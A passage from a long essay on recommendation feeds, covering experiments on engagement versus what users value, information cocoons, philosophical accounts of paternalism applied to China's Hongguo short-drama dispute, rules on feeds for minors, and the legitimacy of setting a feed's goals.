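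Twitter's tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked timeline than with the chronological one. The extra time therefore came with almost no gain in what users said they wanted, and with a loss on political content. Engagement still had some value as a proxy, because the chronological timeline did slightly worse overall. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than American Twitter users as a whole, and the comparison covered only one point in time.

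### Experiments that changed the feed

Ratings of single tweets don't show what a feed does to people over weeks. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. In related experiments, they removed reshared posts or demoted like-minded sources. People with the chronological feed used the platforms less, but none of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation.

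*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment in which people who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. The activists they had started to follow would still appear in a chronological feed, which helps explain why switching the algorithm off changed so little. The Meta study switched the algorithm off for people who already used it, so it could have missed an effect of this kind.

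The finding depends on about 1,200 people who had been on the chronological feed before the experiment, and they may differ from people who keep the default. In this group, the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no measurable effect on well-being or on hostility between the parties, so the extra engagement was not a sign that people were better or worse off.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) kept X's algorithm and moved only hostile political posts. A language model marked posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity or support for undemocratic practices. A browser extension then pushed these posts down in some users' feeds and added more of them to others'. The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with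 1,256 users, whose feeds stayed unchanged for three of those days.

People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group, on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The 95 percent interval for the warming was wide, from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts also reported feeling less angry and sad while scrolling, but not in the survey afterwards.

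Likes, reposts and time on X did not change significantly in any group, and 74 percent of participants noticed no effect on their experience. A company that measured only engagement would not have detected the change in its users' feelings about the other party.

The largest test of this sort ran from September 2024 to February 2025. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, Reddit and X, and compared five new rankings with the platforms' own. One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and another did the same but also moved down insults and outrage. The other three added posts that defied party stereotypes, posts that a language model predicted both parties would value, or news from 95 credible outlets.

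Taken together, the new rankings reduced hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other shrank by 1.5 degrees, about as much as it has grown every two and a half years in recent decades. The researchers had registered ten main outcomes in advance and found significant changes in only three, so one of those three could be due to chance. However, all five rankings moved polarisation in the direction Piccardi and colleagues had found.

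The effects on time spent were tiny and mixed. People spent 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The increase on X suggests that its own ranking had not maximised these users' time there. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so the effects on phones are unknown.

Users reported a slightly worse experience, by 0.038 standard deviations. The ranking that added news reduced polarisation by 0.044 but worsened the experience by 0.068, so it may have been good for the public but unwelcome to users. The ranking that raised constructive posts and lowered toxic ones avoided this conflict, reducing polarisation by 0.042 with no significant worsening of the experience. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* reports a field experiment on the social network Bluesky in which a new ranking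 gave users a more accurate picture of political norms without making the platform less enjoyable.

Polarisation mostly harms the public, so these experiments mainly show that engagement doesn't measure effects on other people. They are weaker evidence that engagement is a poor measure of what users value, because someone can enjoy an angry feed and want more of it even if it makes them treat others worse.

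### Limits that people choose for themselves

People who accept limits on their own use provide better evidence that clicks and watch time can be a poor guide to what users value. The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues offered participants a feature to limit their future screen time. According to The Hamilton Project, participants were willing to pay to keep the feature after the experiment. Using social media less also reduced problems such as losing sleep and staying on longer than intended, and modestly improved well-being. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song attributed 31 percent of social media use to self-control problems. That figure comes from an economic model fitted to the experiment, so it depends on the model's assumptions.

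An offer to pay for a limit on watch time is stronger evidence than a complaint in a survey, because the person gives something up. But the offer only shows how long she wants to watch and doesn't show which videos she wants to see.

Later experiments changed personalisation rather than time spent on the app. In *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022), researchers paid Douyin users to give up either personalised recommendations or the whole app for four weeks. Compared with a control group, people who gave up personalisation used Douyin less afterwards, reported working or studying more efficiently, and thought worse of the app. People who gave up Douyin went back to using it about as much as before, and their mental health was worse. Neither group's opinions became more or less polarised.

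The method may exaggerate the role of the algorithm. *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage* (Gao, 2022) registers what appears to be the same trial, in which participants switched off personalisation by logging out of their accounts. Logging out probably also removes easy access to friends and followed creators, which could reduce use by itself. *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction*, by Gao, Gao and colleagues, describes the plan for a newer trial, which has the same weakness but supplements people's own reports of their efficiency with tests of reasoning and attention.

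*For you vs. for everyone* (2025), a University of Amsterdam study, followed 88 TikTok users through a normal week and then a week with a less personalised feed. In the second week they opened the app less often and spent less time on it. They also felt more in control of their use but enjoyed it less. Whether they were better off depends on how much enjoyment each person would give up for control, which time spent on the app does not measure.

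Another Chinese trial tests whether people would choose the less personalised feed themselves. *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin’s Personalized Recommendation Algorithm* (Gao, Lyu and Meng, 2025) describes a plan to assign 1,200 Douyin users to three equal groups between May and July 2025. One group would read that turning off personalisation helps against overuse and, a week later, that it broadens one's sources of information. A second group would read the same messages in reverse order, and a control group would read unrelated text. Participants would upload screenshots of the setting so that the researchers need not rely on self-reports.

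The registry entry contains no results, but the design could separate several explanations. If many people switch personalisation off and leave it off, they had probably kept the default because they did not know about the setting or its effects. If they switch it off and then back on, they may have given in to impulse, or they may have disliked the other feed. The researchers plan to ask about such reasons and to check again four weeks after the main study. They calculate that each group is large enough to detect a difference of about ten percentage points in how many people turn personalisation off, so the trial could miss a smaller one.

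### How narrow an information cocoon is

China's campaign against information cocoons treats narrow feeds as a fault of the algorithm, but Dou describes the cocoon as people's own tendency to gravitate toward content that matches their interests. A football fan whose feed is mostly football may have what she wants. To show that the algorithm is at fault, a researcher has to find that it narrows what she sees more than her own choices would.

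In *An Exploratory Study of Information Cocoon on Short-form Video Platform* (2022), Li, Gao and colleagues from Tsinghua University and Kuaishou examined a year of records from new users. Such records can show whether feeds become narrower, but it is hard to separate the algorithm's influence from users' gradual discovery of what they like. In another project, Tsinghua University researchers combined large-scale data with a model borrowed from statistical physics. They concluded that cocoons can arise from the way users and algorithms respond to each other, and that a thumbs-down can help break them. This works only if the app keeps acting on the thumbs-down, and the Commission's case against TikTok suggests that not every app does.

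Researchers also lack a settled way to measure a cocoon. *Understanding the Information Cocoon* (2025), a study of news recommendation, points out that the existing measures have had little testing and that most studies look at a single round of recommendations. The choice of measure can reverse a result. Suppose 91 of one person's last hundred videos are about football and the other nine are each on a different subject, while another person's are half football and half astronomy. The first person's feed is five times as broad if we count subjects (ten against two), but much narrower if we compare the share taken up by the largest subject (91 percent against 50).

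The evidence for cocoons in US political news is weak. Gauthier and colleagues note that studies of Google's search engine and YouTube found little sign of them. In their data from X, conservative posts made up a small share of the political posts Democrats saw, but the share was higher in the algorithmic feed (9.3 percent) than in the chronological feed of accounts they chose to follow (5.4 percent).

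These results don't apply directly to a Chinese pensioner whose feed shows only health advice. They also don't refute the Commission's findings about rabbit holes on TikTok, because a feed can be politically varied and still show a teenager hundreds of dieting videos. Feeds plausibly narrow what some people see, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much or for how many people.

### Whether surveys do better

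If watch time is a poor guide to what users value, the obvious alternative is to ask them. Milli and colleagues built a hypothetical timeline for each participant from the ten tweets that person liked best out of roughly twenty they had rated. These timelines contained less anger and made readers happier than Twitter's ranking did. A preference for the new timelines would prove nothing, because participants' own answers had selected the tweets, but the emotional difference is a separate sign of improvement.

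The new timelines were less partisan mainly because they left out tweets from the other side. They contained fewer attacks on the reader's own party and about as many attacks on its opponents. A ranking built on what users say they want could make a feed more pleasant but more one-sided. When the researchers ranked less hostile tweets above equally rated ones, hostility fell a good deal without making the timelines more one-sided. They had only twenty tweets to choose from, so they couldn't test whether people would welcome polite posts from opponents if a platform offered enough of them.

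A common objection is that people answer surveys according to what they think they should want. Someone may ask for science documentaries but skip every one that appears, and she would soon leave a feed that kept recommending them. The Twitter ratings suggest that this doesn't fully explain people's answers, because participants who wanted to look fair-minded would have rejected attacks on their opponents, and participants generally didn't.

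Surveys have other weaknesses. Most people in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues noticed no effect on their experience, so asking them what they thought of the new feed would have revealed little. Feeds also influence considered choices. Following an account is about as deliberate as anything people do on X, yet Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm changed whom people followed. The interests people report in a survey may likewise partly reflect what their feeds have already shown them.

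Kleinberg and colleagues propose a more modest use of surveys, as a check on engagement. A company could ask users how long they had meant to stay and compare their answers with how long they actually stayed. In the example, a user who wanted to watch five videos and watched seven would reveal a strong pull. The company could then rely less on watch time for the kinds of content where the gap is large. It shouldn't try to eliminate regret altogether, because it could achieve that by having people never open the app.

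The experiments best support this modest use. Surveys and self-imposed limits provide information that clicks lack, but nobody has shown that they could replace clicks in ranking millions of videos, most of which no one has rated. If the Commission's demand that TikTok rank by what users say they want means ignoring viewing time entirely, it goes further than this evidence supports.

### What officials would have to know

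The weaknesses of clicks and surveys don't show that the state is a better judge of what users value. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that even a selfless outsider, such as the maker of a browser tool that re-ranks a feed for the user's benefit, would have to rely on engagement if they had no other information. Officials are in the same position unless they collect their own evidence. The Commission can demand a company's surveys and test results, but it would learn only what the company already knows about what users do and say.

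The Prosocial Ranking Challenge comes closest to a test of outsiders choosing what a feed should favour. Expert judges selected three of the five rankings, and the research team chose the other two. The rankings produced a very small gain for the public, a slightly worse experience for users, and no detectable change in well-being or knowledge of the news. The people choosing were specialists rather than officials with an interest in the outcome, and they published their methods and tried to treat both parties alike.

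None of these experiments compared a feed built on "positive energy" with one built on users' considered choices. Douyin or Weibo could run that comparison by randomly assigning users to its own ranking, one based on users' survey answers, or one based on officials' preferences. After three months, the company could let everyone try all three and choose which to keep. If most people kept the officials' feed without pressure, that would give some support to the claim that the state knows better.

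Even without such a test, officials can learn that a feed harms some users. If trials found that long runs of dieting videos make some teenagers ill, a regulator would have grounds to limit those runs without knowing what any particular teenager values. It would still not know from the trials what to show those teenagers instead.

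## When limiting a feed for the user's own good is paternalism

A rule that interrupts a series of dieting videos overrides what a teenager would have kept watching, for the sake of her health. Philosophers call this kind of interference paternalism. Many people use the word as a criticism, but the philosopher Gerald Dworkin prefers to define it neutrally and then ask whether a particular act is justified.

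In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Dworkin proposes that an act is paternalistic toward a person if it interferes with her liberty or autonomy, she has not consented to it, and the actor does it only because he believes it will improve her welfare or promote her interests, values or good.

Dworkin calls interference the trickiest of the three conditions to pin down, and his clear cases are threats, lies and imposed requirements. When a law makes a company rank a video lower, the interference is mild because the viewer can still search for the video, though she can't search for something she has never heard of. Lack of consent is simpler to establish, because a viewer who doesn't know that the ranking has changed hasn't agreed to it, and the condition doesn't require her to have refused.

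The word "only" is a bigger problem, because legislators usually have several reasons for a law. Dworkin himself wonders whether it is too strict. A practical test is to ask how much of the case for a rule would remain if the rule did the viewer herself no good. A rule is more paternalistic when less of that case would remain.

### Means, ends and the company in between

John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to step onto a damaged bridge shows the difference between two kinds of paternalism. A soft paternalist would stop the man only to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him cross if he knows and still wants to. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then.

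A separate distinction is between weak paternalists, who interfere only with means that defeat a person's own ends, and strong paternalists, who also correct the ends. Suppose a woman plans to stop watching at eleven but is still watching at one. Helping her stop serves her own plan. Her neighbour happily spends every evening on revenge dramas, and a rule meant to turn him toward books would replace his plan with someone else's.

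Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, draws a similar line between standards inside and outside a person's own point of view, but counts the person's "true" or "ideal" self as inside. This makes the line easier to abuse, because an official can always claim that a person's ideal self would prefer books. For feeds, it is safer to rely on wishes that people have expressed, such as a bedtime they set themselves.

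A law on feeds can be paternalistic even though it binds ByteDance or Meta rather than the viewer. Dworkin discusses a ban on making cigarettes, which restricts manufacturers to protect smokers. He calls it impure paternalism because the smokers accept the risk. A ban on factory smoke is different because the neighbours never agreed to breathe it. Much of the argument about feeds is over which case they resemble. If viewers understand how an app keeps them watching and choose it anyway, they resemble the smokers. If the company hides how the app does this, a rule against it is closer to a law against fraud.

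Perfectionism is one of three other reasons for interfering with a feed that are easy to confuse with paternalism. It is the view that the state may promote ways of living it judges better, whether or not people want them. It rests on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) calls an objective account of the good. A perfectionist state can fund an orchestra without restricting what anyone does, so perfectionism need not be paternalistic. Paternalism also doesn't require a theory of the good life, since a paternalist can simply help people get the sleep they already want. The two overlap when a state restricts light entertainment because it believes that a life spent on it is a poor life for the person living it.

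The state may also act to prevent harm to other people. Mill thought this was the only good reason to use force against an adult, and Dworkin's 1972 article *Paternalism* starts from the passage where he says so. Finally, a government may want something for itself, such as praise.

### Sorting the clauses

| Rule | Whom it mainly serves | What kind of rule it is |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on addictive models (China, Article 8) | The viewer | Impure paternalism |
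| Protection of minors (China, Article 18; DSA, Article 28) | The child | Paternalism toward children |
| Off switch (China, Article 17; DSA, Article 38) | The viewer, as she sees it | Not paternalism |
| Diversity (China, Article 12 and the cocoon campaign) | The viewer or public debate | Depends on the reason |
| Risks to elections (DSA, Article 34) | Other people | Preventing harm to others |
| Mainstream values (China, Articles 6 and 11) | The state, and by its own account society | Mostly state interest or perfectionism |

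The ban on addictive models is soft paternalism toward the woman who wanted to stop at eleven and hard paternalism toward her neighbour, who uses the same app. A single rule for everyone can hardly avoid this. The off switch is not paternalistic, because the viewer decides whether to use it.

Whether a duty to diversify feeds is paternalistic depends on its purpose. If a football fan has asked for more variety, adding astronomy to her feed follows her request. If she hasn't, adding it to broaden her mind is paternalistic. It is also perfectionist if the reason is that a broad mind is better whatever she thinks. A regulator who requires variety so that citizens meet opposing arguments before they vote is acting for the public.

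The duty to promote mainstream values is mostly not paternalistic. Suppose a trial showed that people who read celebrity gossip sleep well, feel well and regret nothing. There would then be no case for protecting them from gossip, but Article 11 would still require approved topics on the hot-search list, because its aim is to guide public opinion rather than to prevent harm to readers.

A perfectionist might defend a place for traditional culture among the approved content, and some officials may sincerely believe that uplifting stories improve viewers' character, a motive Dworkin would call moral paternalism. Neither reason extends easily to economic achievements and national unity, which are on the same official list. Calling the whole duty paternalistic is too generous, since the word implies that the state is acting for the viewer's sake.

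### A quarrel over 150 minutes

Nearly every argument about paternalism and feeds came up in China in October and November 2026, in a dispute over Hongguo, ByteDance's free short-drama app. Its episodes last a few minutes and tend to end on a reversal. The app makes its money from advertising, so it earns more when people watch longer.

On 26 October the financial journalist Qin Shuo wrote that the Chinese internet had entered "ByteDance time". According to Yicai's *中国互联网是否存在“字节时间”？* (2026), he cited figures from the bank Nomura on the fifty apps where people spend the most time. ByteDance's apps took 40.9 percent of that time in July, and its rival Tencent's took 29.1 percent. Li Liang, a vice-president of ByteDance's Douyin Group, called the phrase extremely imprecise and said no company's lead in short dramas was secure. Qin sued Li on 2 November.

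The figure of 150 minutes comes from the data firm QuestMobile. Zou and Tan (2026) report in *红果月均使用时长超8300亿分钟，短剧创作者赚钱更难了* that Hongguo's users averaged about 151 minutes a day in the third quarter, up from 125 in February and more than users of any other app of its size. They also put total viewing in July and August at about 832 billion minutes a month.

Gao Heng's *红果开始给自己踩刹车了* (2026) gives 403 million monthly and 177 million daily users for the same two months. Dividing the total by 31 days and by the daily users gives about 152 minutes, so the famous average seems to describe people who open the app on a given day. Spread over everyone who opens it in a month, the average is about 67 minutes a day. Some users' screenshots indicate that they watch for ten hours, but neither average shows how many people do.

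### The case for stepping in

The paternalist case for limiting an app like Hongguo needs four premises:

1. Users do things on the app that they would not endorse on reflection.
2. The app causes this or exploits it.
3. Users cannot correct it alone.
4. The state can correct it at an acceptable cost to freedom.

Some viewers regret how long they watch. Lei Chen (2026), in *红果短剧年底告别金币，防沉迷压力大*, quotes a viewer who asked Hongguo to turn on an anti-addiction feature because they wanted to sleep. This fits the experiments in which people paid to limit their own screen time. *New Weekly* (2026), a Chinese magazine, found that many people who checked their screen time during the dispute were shocked to see seven or eight hours a day, although that total covers every app, including time spent on messages and work.

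But it isn't obvious that the reflective self should take priority. *人民需要红果，红果需要什么？* (2026), a pseudonymous essay on the business site Huxiu, argues that for someone who has stood at an assembly line for twelve hours, the alternative to Hongguo is staring at the ceiling, not reading a book. It contends that denying that worker's need is more arrogant than serving it badly. Mill similarly held that a person's way of life is best "because it is his own mode".

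The essay is right about this viewer, but he falls outside the premise, which covers people whose own wishes conflict, such as the one who wanted to sleep. Counting minutes can't distinguish the two cases. Luo Yidan (2026) illustrates this in *“字节时间”之争，争的是“网民时间”的定义权* with a programmer who may earn the boss's praise for spending all day in a coding tool and a schoolchild who gets into trouble for spending as long on a game. Deciding which hours need a limit requires a value judgment, and the premise is sound only when viewers make that judgment about themselves.

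Whether the app is to blame is harder to settle. *人民网三评“字节时间”之争* (2026), three commentaries from the website of the party newspaper People's Daily, points to autoplay, which removes the need to press play, endless scrolling, which removes the natural stopping point, and Hongguo's coins, which reward viewing time. Li replied that short dramas differ from traditional ones only in form. Serial novelists used cliffhangers long before smartphones existed, and exhausting jobs create demand for easy entertainment whatever features an app has.

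An app can drop these features and keep the dramas, however, so the features' effects can be measured. Lei reports that 33,000 coins are worth one yuan and that a day's viewing earns a few tenths of a yuan, yet he thinks the coins made watching feel like a task to complete. He also says the constant plot reversals are the deeper cause.

Hongguo's withdrawal of the coins could show who is right. Users who joined from 1 November get none, and existing users lose theirs by 31 December. If existing users watch almost as much afterwards, the coins were not what kept them watching. The evidence won't be conclusive, though, because public criticism and new shows could also change viewing over the same months.

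People who reject the third premise say that the phone is in your own hands, and that anyone can delete Hongguo or set a timer. Liu Xiaoqing (2026) answers in *读懂“字节时间”背后的公众关切* that the company has already chosen the options and the techniques that keep people watching. The People.cn commentaries add that staying takes almost no action, whereas leaving requires judgment and a decision. Their writer grants that adults have self-control but calls the contest unfair.

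This shows that stopping is harder than it needs to be, but not that viewers can't do it. In *效率之外，算法的伦理之思* (2026), an associate professor at Fudan University recommends modest habits, such as searching for unfamiliar subjects and checking a source before sharing a shocking clip. The professor adds that leaving all the risk to the public would be unfair. For a capable adult, the premise may justify only an easier way to stop.

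The premise is stronger for some older viewers. By Lei's figures, short-drama apps have about 46.5 million older monthly users, and nearly nine in ten of them use Hongguo. Reporters who visited villages in Henan province found old people living alone who watched AI-made dramas for more than ten hours a day. Some had dizziness or nausea. A time limit might relieve the dizziness, but it would also take away the company the dramas provide in the evening without replacing it.

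Competition is a better reason to think that users and well-meaning companies can't fix the problem alone. In October WeChat launched its own free short-drama service. It also began basing producers' share of revenue on average viewing time per person instead of the number of plays. If Hongguo's feed stopped aiming for watch time, producers could still earn more elsewhere by making dramas that people find hard to stop watching.

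Mill's main objection to the state limiting adults for their own good is that it will probably interfere wrongly and in the wrong place, because adults know their own circumstances best and care most about their own lives. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered in the 1960s that Mill had overrated people's judgment, since passing desires, inner compulsion and manipulation by others all distort it. Dworkin also defends some limits, such as compulsory seat belts, arguing that people might reasonably agree to them in advance because they know they undervalue future benefits.

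The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that governments help people reach their own goals by "nudging" them, which means changing how options are presented without removing any. In a modern version of Mill's worry, critics who draw on public-choice theory, the economic study of how officials and voters behave, reply that officials have biases too. The economist Edward Glaeser argued in 2006 that officials may correct their errors less readily than private people do, because other people suffer the consequences, and that interest groups can influence a few officials more easily than millions of consumers.

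Thaler and Sunstein's best answer is that someone has to choose a default, because an app must either start the next episode automatically or wait. If the state sets no rule, a company that profits from longer viewing decides, so we should compare the official's likely mistakes with the company's. This is a good defense of a rule about autoplay, but not of letting officials choose the dramas, because an app can work without their choice.

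The People.cn commentaries show how easily one turns into the other. They list what users are owed, including clear information about the algorithm and the ability to stop at any time, but also a guaranteed, stable place in the feed for official information and "positive energy". Guaranteeing a place for that content does nothing for a viewer who wants to put the phone down, so the fourth premise is plausible only for rules that leave the choice of content alone.

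### Does attention have a public side?

People who defend viewing as a matter of personal discipline can accept all four premises for some viewers and still object that everyone else should be left alone. Party media also had an argument that doesn't depend on the viewer's own good. According to *人民网锐评“中国互联网进入字节时间”* (2026), a People.cn commentary from 2 November, public life needs shared experience, and people who no longer see similar facts can't argue or compromise about them. Saying "it's my evening" doesn't answer this argument, because the claim is that private viewing by millions of people adds up to a public loss.

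*读懂注意力的公共分量* (2026), published in People's Daily on 23 November, argues on economic grounds that time spent on deep reading, skilled practice and research becomes human capital, which supports new technology and industry, and that platforms should therefore make attention benefit China's modernisation as well as themselves. It also blames endless scrolling and personalised recommendation for "negative externalities", economists' term for harms to third parties.

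The article's examples are children who can't concentrate on a long text and adults who scroll when they should be resting. These harms fall mainly on the viewers, so the argument is largely paternalist, though it is framed in terms of externalities. A lorry driver who falls asleep at the wheel after a night of watching dramas, or a parent who neglects a child, would be a real case of harm to others.

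The argument about human capital does concern other people, but it has no obvious limit. It would apply equally to mahjong, televised football or a long dinner. Mill thought society could tolerate this kind of indirect harm for the sake of freedom. He would have intervened when a person failed in a definite duty to somebody, as a neglectful parent does. A government that values an evening by its contribution to industry also ignores what the evening is worth to the person who spends it.

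Shared experience is a better reason to limit a feed, but it fits Hongguo poorly because it concerns what people watch rather than how long they watch. Somebody who spends 150 minutes on the country's most popular drama is sharing an experience with millions of others. The argument applies better to news feeds, but the experiments that changed such feeds found small effects on political hostility.

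Other critics cared most about the quality of the culture. Yu Dawei (2026) wrote in *如何看待“字节时间”*, a column for the business outlet Caixin, that an era's intellectual and spiritual life must not sink entirely into shallow stimulation. This perfectionist complaint would apply even if every viewer were content.

Li answered the criticism on its own terms, recommending dramas about history and medicine and saying that some of the revenge stories had positive values at heart. Zeng Yuli (2026), in *短剧长剧没有优劣之分？*, objected that better shows don't change the effects of the format or the algorithm. Li's defence also weakens the case for a viewer who just wants a silly story after work. If a drama must be justified by its values, that viewer loses his best argument, which is that nobody else needs to approve of it.

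China's Measures for the Development of Micro-Dramas, in force since 1 September 2026, forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction and require services to recommend high-quality dramas first. Supporters of the ban can cite what viewers say about themselves, but the requirement to favour quality depends on somebody deciding what quality is.

### How much choice each remedy leaves

The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope sets demanding conditions for hard paternalism, including strong evidence, a significant harm and the absence of any acceptable alternative that restricts autonomy less. We can apply the last condition by comparing how much each remedy would burden a hypothetical contented viewer who wants to watch 75 two-minute episodes, or 150 minutes in total.

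| Remedy | Cost to the contented viewer |
|---|---|
| An off switch for recommendations | None, if she leaves it alone |
| A reminder to rest | One tap to dismiss it |
| Autoplay off by default | 74 taps, or one change in the settings |
| A 60-minute limit she can lift | Lifting it |
| A fixed 60-minute limit | 90 minutes of viewing she wanted |
| A ban on coins | A few tenths of a yuan |

The coins show that a ban isn't always the harshest remedy. Banning one of the company's practices can take almost nothing from viewers, whereas a fixed limit on viewing removes more than half of this viewer's evening viewing. It makes more sense to rank remedies by what they take from the user than by how severe they sound.

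Off switches leave users the most choice, but they help few people if they are hard to find or do not last, which is why the Dutch court ordered Meta to make users' choices persist. An off switch for recommendations also doesn't address the problem in this case, because a viewer who turns recommendations off can still be carried from one episode of the same drama to the next.

Reminders add friction, a small effort or pause. Hongguo introduced rest and sleep reminders on 23 October, three days before Qin's article. They appear after long or late viewing as messages from characters in the dramas, and they don't force anyone to stop. Using the characters may make the reminders more effective, but it also raises a worry about manipulation. In an earlier version of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Paternalism* (2002), Dworkin counts playing on people's emotions as manipulation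 and says that manipulative nudges may infringe autonomy. A plain clock on the screen would avoid this worry.

The case for turning autoplay off by default is stronger. A contented viewer who leaves the setting alone has to tap 74 times, which takes little more than a minute at one second per tap. Those taps give the woman who meant to stop at eleven 74 chances to remember her plan. The People.cn commentaries rightly argue that defaults are easier to regulate and check than content. An inspector can see in seconds whether the next episode starts by itself, without having to judge what makes a drama good. Nobody has published a trial of this default on Hongguo, so its effect on viewing there remains a guess.

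A limit that a viewer sets for herself isn't paternalism, because she has consented to it. An app could ask every new user to choose a daily limit, with "none" among the options, and make the choice slow to reverse late at night. A fixed limit for all adults would be hard paternalism toward everyone who wants to keep watching, and the evidence on Hongguo falls far short of meeting Pope's conditions for that.

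### Children and their parents

Mill reversed the burden of proof for children, so those who oppose protecting a child must explain why. Laws can therefore restrict feeds more for minors than for adults, but they differ in who may lift the restriction.

China's minor mode, a restricted setting for phones and apps with content sorted by age, leaves parents much of the decision about limiting a child's use. The CAC's August 2023 draft proposed daily limits of 40 minutes for children under 8, one hour for those under 16 and two hours for those under 18, plus a block from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Parents could grant exemptions. The CAC issued the final guidelines in November 2024.

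The mode does nothing for a child whose parents never turn it on. In Beijing Review, Pan Gaofeng asks whether the mode could start as soon as the app identifies a user as a minor. That would reach more children, but the app would first have to work out every user's age. China is stricter about online games. Since 2021, companies may let minors play only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays, and parents cannot extend the hour.

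New York and California regulate the ranking itself. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, bars platforms from giving users under 18 an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The definition covers feeds that select or order posts using information about the user or the device. Platforms can still show a chronological feed of posts from accounts the child follows. The law therefore turns personalised ranking off by default and lets the parent, but not the child, change that.

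California's SB 976, signed in September 2024, has a similar rule. It also requires a setting that limits a child's time on such feeds to one hour a day unless a parent changes it.

New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. She published a draft in September 2025, and the law was still not in force at the end of that year. The trade group NetChoice challenged California's law on free-speech grounds. In September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block the rule on feeds, but it blocked a requirement to hide like counts by default and left room for individual companies to bring their own challenges. From 1 January 2027, California's law will require platforms to take reasonable steps to establish which users are minors. Until then, the feed rule covers only users whom a platform actually knows to be minors.

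Age checks burden adults, who may have to prove their age to keep the feed they already have. Both laws define an addictive feed by its use of personal data, not by how long people watch. A list of the most popular videos, the same for every child, would be lawful even if it played endlessly. Because the definitions cover posts that users create or share, an app like Hongguo that shows only producers' dramas might fall outside both laws, even if a child watched it for 150 minutes a day.

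## Who is entitled to set a feed's goal

California's legislature gave parents the final say over children's personalised feeds, so a parent can switch one back on, but others could have claimed that authority. Suppose TikTok's managers, an elected parliament and a general who has seized power each forbid the app from showing more than three dieting videos in a row. A teenager would get the same feed, and any benefit from the limit, under all three rules. Most people would still say that the general had no right to make the rule, and some would say the same of the managers.

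Their complaint is about legitimacy, which means having the right to make a binding decision, as distinct from deciding well.

### A good goal and a right to impose it

"Legitimate" has two senses that are easy to confuse here. The sociologist Max Weber called a regime legitimate if the people under it have faith in it, whether from tradition, devotion to a leader or trust in its laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) contrasts this with the normative sense, in which a legitimate authority has the right it claims. If a survey found that most Douyin users approve of "positive energy", the policy would be legitimate in Weber's sense, but the survey wouldn't show whether the CAC has the right to impose it.

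Legitimacy also differs from justice. The philosopher John Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate and still unjust, so a parliament may have the right to pass a foolish rule about feeds. Philip Pettit adds that a state can also impose a just order in the wrong way and so rule illegitimately, as in the small example of the general's limit on dieting videos.

Joseph Raz argued, without starting from elections, that an authority is legitimate over a person if she would better follow the reasons that already apply to her by obeying its directives than by judging for herself. On this view, an unelected health agency with good evidence could have legitimate authority over how many dieting videos a feed shows a teenager who wants to stay well, but it would have none over which party's posts she should read, because it knows no more than she does about her reasons for choosing them. The philosopher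 Fabienne Peter also denies that citizens' support is enough for legitimacy, because a democratic government can fail to do what there is most reason to do.

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, asks which values AI systems in general should follow in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020). He argues that finding the true moral theory would not answer the question, because evidence and argument would not persuade every reasonable person to accept it. Whoever built the theory into a powerful technology would be imposing it on those who rejected it. He therefore looks for principles that people with different values could accept as fair, each for their own reasons. One candidate is human rights, and another comes from Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles without knowing what place in society they will have.

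This test is useful for feeds. Someone who didn't know whether she would be an official, a pop star's agent or a blacklisted journalist could easily agree to a ban on fake accounts. She would be unlikely to let officials fill the front page with content they approve, because she might turn out to be the journalist.

Gabriel allows a society to apply its own principles of justice to AI, within limits, but he denies that merely governing a territory gives someone the right to decide how people there use AI. In a later essay, he argues that AI systems that shape a society's basic institutions must be justified to the public. A feed that carries much of a country's news is a plausible example. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Keeling argue that the slogan that AI should be "helpful, honest and harmless" doesn't take seriously enough the need to justify a system's workings to people.

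Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, analyzes the question in terms of power. On his account, one person has power over another if he can substantially affect her interests, options or beliefs. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) imagines someone who can shift each voter in an evenly divided electorate by a fraction of a percent. That person has a great deal of power over the election despite having almost none over any individual voter.

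Lazar sets three tests for such power. It must serve justified ends (the "what" standard), follow proper procedures (the "how" standard) and be exercised by people with the authority to do so (the "who" standard). During the pandemic, Apple and Google decided how contact-tracing apps on their phones would trade privacy against public health. Lazar thinks that decision belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries, even if the companies chose well.

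Good procedures don't make up for a missing mandate either. In his lecture *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), Lazar discusses Facebook's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that reviews the company's decisions about posts. He finds its rulings often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but Facebook alone decided to create the board. He thinks authority to govern has to come from the people governed, through democratic procedures, and that even a benevolent authoritarian who follows rules lacks that authority.

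Gabriel assumes that people are free and equal, and Lazar relies on individual freedom, social equality and collective self-determination. Someone who ranks social order above these values will not see a test based on them as a refutation, so the Chinese case should first be considered on its own terms.

### The party's claim to provide a healthy internet
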